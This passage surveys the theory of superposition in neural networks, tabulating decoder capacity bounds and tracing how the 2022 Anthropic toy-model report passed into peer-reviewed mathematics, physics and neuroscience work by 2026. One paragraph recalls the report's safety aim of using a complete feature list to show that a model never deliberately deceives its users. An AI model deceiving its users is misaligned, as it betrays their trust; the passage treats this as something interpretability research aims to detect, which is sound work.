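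A sparsity penalty would rule out the rotated latents. When one feature is active with value $t$, the correct latents have a total activation of $t$, while the rotated ones have $t(\cos30^\circ+\sin30^\circ)\approx1.37t$. Both negative analyses use a loss that contains only the reconstruction error, so they are stronger evidence against the belief that good reconstruction is enough than against autoencoders with a well-chosen penalty.

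Finding the correct directions would not be enough to read every feature. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes with one matrix and one activation function. If that function is a ReLU, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues limits how many active features the autoencoder can identify on every input. Vompa suggests that language models may pack features more densely than such an autoencoder can read, and proposes an autoencoder that refines its estimate over several steps.

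### The bounds by decoder

The widths below are for reading features with a known $W$. They leave out constant factors and the dependence on the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

| Decoder | Inputs | What it must get right | Width $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit (classical) | every input with at most $k$ active features | exact values | $k\log(n/k)$ is enough |
| Linear probes (Garg and colleagues) | every input with at most $k$ active, values from $-1$ to 1 | every value within $\varepsilon$ | $k^2\log n$ is enough; $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary |
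| Linear probes with a bias and an increasing activation (Garg and colleagues) | every on/off input with at most $k$ active | which features are active | $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary |
| 2022 decoder, equiangular tight frame (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | every on/off input with at most $k$ active | which features are active | $k^2$ is enough, where such a frame exists |
| 2022 decoder, Gaussian directions (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | every on/off input with at most $k$ active | which features are active | $k^2\log n$ is enough, for most choices of $W$ |
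| 2022 decoder, tight frame with low coherence (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | independent on/off features, $k$ active on average | which features are active, with high probability | $k\log n$ is enough |
| Each direction as its own probe, random directions (Vompa) | a fixed set of $k$ active features, values from $-1$ to 1 | every value within $\varepsilon$, with high probability | $k\log n$ is enough |

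## From web report to conference proceedings: who took up the idea and what changed

The decoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$ came from a company's web report that never went through peer review. Elhage and colleagues published the report on 14 September 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for interpretability research, and also posted it on arXiv, a server for papers that need not be peer reviewed. Mathematicians at American institutions proved several of the 2026 theorems about the decoder. By the summer of that year, papers on superposition had appeared in the proceedings of a learning-theory conference and in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and physicists had presented work on the subject at a meeting of the American Physical Society.

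### Comments instead of referees

Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment and published the comments with the report, a practice partly borrowed from the online journal *Distill*. The commenters included researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Conjecture, and the universities of Berkeley and Tübingen. Several had written their own code from an early draft and got the same results. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at Tübingen, repeated the basic experiments and all of those on individual neurons, and reported identical findings.

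This was better than ordinary refereeing in one respect, since referees seldom rerun experiments. But the authors chose commenters who had already discussed early results with them, and none of the printed comments argues against the main conclusions. Still, the report's acknowledgements credit questions from Kshitij Sachan and Tom McGrath with clarifying the account of phase changes, and the authors later added connections to earlier work after readers pointed them out.

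One comment describes a prediction of the linear representation hypothesis that could easily have failed. Martin Wattenberg, an author of the 2022 report, and colleagues had studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear probe could read the board state from its activations, but a linear probe could not, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Chris Olah suggested that the network might store the board linearly in terms of different features. Neel Nanda then found that a linear probe works if it looks for the current player's pieces and the opponent's, instead of black and white. When he edited the activations along the probe's directions to represent a different board, the network played moves that were legal on that board. This is good evidence for linear storage in that network, though it doesn't show that the features overlap.

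### The publication record

The table lists the main works by date. A preprint or web report has had no peer review in that form.

| Date | Work | Authors' institutions | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic, Harvard | web report and arXiv, never peer reviewed |
| October 2022 | Scherlis and colleagues | mostly Redwood Research | preprint and forum post |
| November 2023 | *Incidental polysemanticity* | mostly Stanford | forum post, not peer reviewed |
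| 2024 | Lecomte and colleagues | mostly Stanford | workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Anthropic | web report, not peer reviewed; on arXiv from May 2026 |
| 2024 | Adler and Shavit | MIT | preprint |
| 2025 | Engels and colleagues | MIT | ICLR proceedings, after a 2024 preprint |
| 2025 | Bereska and colleagues | University of Amsterdam and others | journal article, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
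| December 2025 | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | MIT | main conference paper and talk at NeurIPS, after a May 2025 preprint |
| June–July 2026 | Garg and colleagues | Cornell | proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory |
| 2026 | Klindt and colleagues | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and others | review article, *Nature Machine Intelligence* |
| 2026 | Shi and colleagues | Cambridge, New South Wales, Sydney | survey, preprint |
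| August 2026 | Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Colorado School of Mines, Air Force Institute of Technology, Colorado State, Ohio State | preprint |

Much of the other theory from 2023 and 2024 also first circulated as preprints, including *The Persian Rug* and the analysis of polygons by Chen, Lau and colleagues. Researchers don't always notice when a preprint later passes review. In August 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues still listed the MIT scaling paper as a preprint, eight months after it appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

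*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* also received the most visible recognition when NeurIPS (2025) named it one of three runners-up to its four best papers. The prize committees had to pick "highly impactful" papers, so the prize is good evidence that the subject had reached mainstream machine learning, but it adds little to the evidence that overlap causes the scaling of language models.

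Peer review is an imperfect guide to reliability here. The toy experiments of 2022 were not peer reviewed, but at least five outside groups or individuals reproduced some of them. In the abstract of their peer-reviewed journal article, Bereska and colleagues present their results as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, but their count of effective features doesn't measure how much directions overlap.

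Access matters at least as much, because researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect the activations of its commercial models, whereas anyone can train a toy network on a laptop. Shi and colleagues compared four published measurements of how much sparse autoencoders and related tools explain or leave out. One came from a refereed paper and the other three from Anthropic's own reports, including the finding in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the autoencoders explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Referees could have questioned the method, but they couldn't have repeated the measurement without access to the model.

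### Who carried the idea across

AI safety researchers were the first to develop the theory. Sachan was an intern at Redwood Research when he reproduced the phase diagrams that led to the capacity paper. His co-author Adam Jermyn had moved from computational astrophysics to alignment research, and by May 2024 he had co-written *Scaling Monosemanticity* at Anthropic. Another of the 2022 commenters, Spencer Becker-Kahn, was a scholar in the programme now called MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

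Ivanitskiy and colleagues also acknowledge MATS, which supported Michael Ivanitskiy, who works in applied mathematics at the Colorado School of Mines. The US National Science Foundation supported him too, along with John Jasper and Dustin Mixon, and two Air Force research bodies supported Emily King through a summer fellowship for university faculty. Safety funders and ordinary science funders therefore both contributed to the paper. The acknowledgements don't explain why the authors chose the subject, however, and the science grants may well cover much broader work in mathematics.

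The bibliography is similarly mixed. It includes the 1952 paper in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* that introduced frames, and a 2022 AI Alignment Forum post on sparse autoencoders, which is cited like a journal article, with volume and page numbers.

To find the exact limit of the 2022 decoder, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a new result in frame theory. They showed that in an equiangular tight frame with $n>m+1$, at most one vector can have inner products with the others that are predominantly of one sign. They expect this to interest frame theorists who don't work on neural networks.

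University theorists were involved from the beginning. Before publishing the 2022 report, Elhage and colleagues discussed their results with Piotr Indyk and Alex Dimakis, computer scientists who work on compressed sensing, and with the computational neuroscientist Dan Yamins. Fred Zhang, of the theory group at Berkeley, explained why capacities tend to add up to the width. The report had already borrowed the lower bound from compressed sensing, and later papers borrowed more from that field.

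Physicists came to superposition through scaling laws. The slides for *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* name MIT's departments of physics and mechanical engineering, and their title page cites two papers, a 2020 study of scaling laws and the 2022 superposition report, both co-written by Jared Kaplan. The programme of the American Physical Society's March 2026 meeting included the scaling work and *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, a talk that applied statistical mechanics and catastrophe theory to toy models. Catastrophe theory studies how a system's stable state can jump when its parameters change smoothly.

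The idea was less new to neuroscientists, who had long studied distributed codes. Elhage and colleagues thought their work differed from the neuroscience they had read mainly in the importance it gave to how often features occur together. A brain area can compress its code heavily if the items it represents never occur together, but it needs separate directions if it must represent them all at once. Some neuroscientists had proposed that brain areas compress their codes only to send signals over long distances. The 2022 absolute-value network suggested that a population of neurons might also compute with a partly compressed code, without expanding it first.

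The report left out the binding problem, which neuroscientists consider important. If an image contains a red triangle and a blue square, a list of the active features "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" doesn't specify which colour goes with which shape. This problem arises even if every feature has its own neuron.

Lecomte and colleagues called the forum version of their paper "Incidental polysemanticity". They made the connection to neuroscience explicit in the title of the workshop version, which refers to an alternative origin of "mixed selectivity", the neuroscientists' term. Two years later, Klindt and colleagues combined theoretical neuroscience with identifiability theory and compressed sensing in a review. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's repository files the review under neurobiology.

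### From solving superposition to counting features

The 2022 report had a practical aim that most of the later theory doesn't share. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. With a complete list of the model's features, researchers could make claims about all of them, and so cover dangers nobody had thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues expected even a safe model to have a feature for deception, since any model of the world needs to represent it. But researchers might be able to show that no deception feature takes part in a particular circuit.

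Because of superposition, researchers can't use a list of neurons as the list of features and have to find the features' directions first. Elhage and colleagues called any method of obtaining the full list of features a solution to superposition, and they considered three approaches: training models that don't have superposition, finding the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or reducing superposition during training to make the directions easier to find. The first is easy in a toy model, where a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss.

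Most later theorists asked how many features a layer can hold and who can read them. The abstracts of Garg and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't mention safety, although three of the four discuss interpretability or the linear storage of features in language models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues begin their introduction by asking how the human brain stores information, even though a safety organisation helped fund the work.

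Lecomte and colleagues still included the safety motivation in their workshop abstract and listed "AI safety" among the keywords. In the scaling work, a different practical aim replaced it. The physics meeting abstract for *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* expresses hope for architectures that perform better with less computation and fewer parameters. Elhage and colleagues had also recognised that superposition lets a network behave like a larger one, but they saw this mainly as a reason superposition would be hard to remove.

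The change of aim affects how people interpret the same kind of bound. Elhage and colleagues called the compressed-sensing limit at a fixed $p$ good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. The limit still allows large numbers of features when they are very rare, but they hoped this was an artefact of the proof. Garg and colleagues took the exponential growth at a fixed $k$ as theoretical evidence for the superposition hypothesis. But that growth shows only that storage in superposition is possible, not that language models use it.

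### Definitions, decoders and physics

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) deliberately avoided a firm definition of a feature, and cited the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos on the danger of settling definitions too early. Superposition meant that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. That was enough for toy models with known features, but a theorem needs to specify what it means to read a feature back.

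Garg and colleagues distinguished storing features linearly from reading them linearly, with a stated tolerance. Shi and colleagues adopted the two-part definition based on overlap and recoverability, and sorted decoders into four classes: linear maps with a constant term, linear maps followed by a fixed function on each output, sparse optimisation, and any decoder. Bereska and colleagues defined superposition as lossy compression and measured it by counting effective features.

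These definitions are more precise than the 2022 definition, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. A claim that superposition has increased or decreased is therefore incomplete without the definition used and, where it matters, the decoder.

The proofs also required simpler targets. Ivanitskiy and colleagues considered only which features are active, so their theorems no longer cover how accurately a network reproduces a feature's strength.

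Elhage and colleagues compared the sudden changes in feature capacity during training to jumps between energy levels. They also saw a resemblance to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical conductance of a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field has plateaus at fractional values. Features cluster in a similar way at capacities such as $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac25$, but the report offered no derivation connecting the two. The later solutions of the toy model don't use this comparison, though they do use physicists' methods. Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated when one polygon should replace another, and Guo and colleagues calculated how the number of stored features grows with width.

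*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* kept the same model but changed how it was presented between the preprint and the conference version. The preprint abstract started from two empirical principles about language models, one of which was that they represent more things than they have dimensions. The abstract in the NeurIPS programme instead describes the work as "based on Anthropic's toy model", which makes the debt to the 2022 report much clearer. Neither abstract shows whether referees asked for the change.

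### From hypothesis to premise

Anthropic acknowledged the outside theory in a short section of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes superposition as arguably just a matter of taking compressed sensing and frames seriously in the context of neural networks. The section cites three developments since the 2022 report: the capacity account of Scherlis and colleagues, work by Tom Henighan and others on memorisation in toy models, and work by Dmitry Vaintrob and others on computing in superposition. Jermyn co-wrote both the capacity paper and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and Henighan is the corresponding author for the latter. The text dates from May 2024, so its appearance on arXiv two years later doesn't show what Anthropic thought of the theorems of 2026.

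The same document calls features and superposition a pragmatically useful theory that "still isn't that tested". Two years later, Klindt and colleagues wrote of "ample evidence" for superposition in neural networks, as did Ivanitskiy and colleagues. The second group cites word vectors that are sums of several meanings, and sparse autoencoders that split the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into recognisable concepts. The word vectors are fairly direct evidence of overlap, but the autoencoders are weaker evidence because their design assumes the sparse sums they find.
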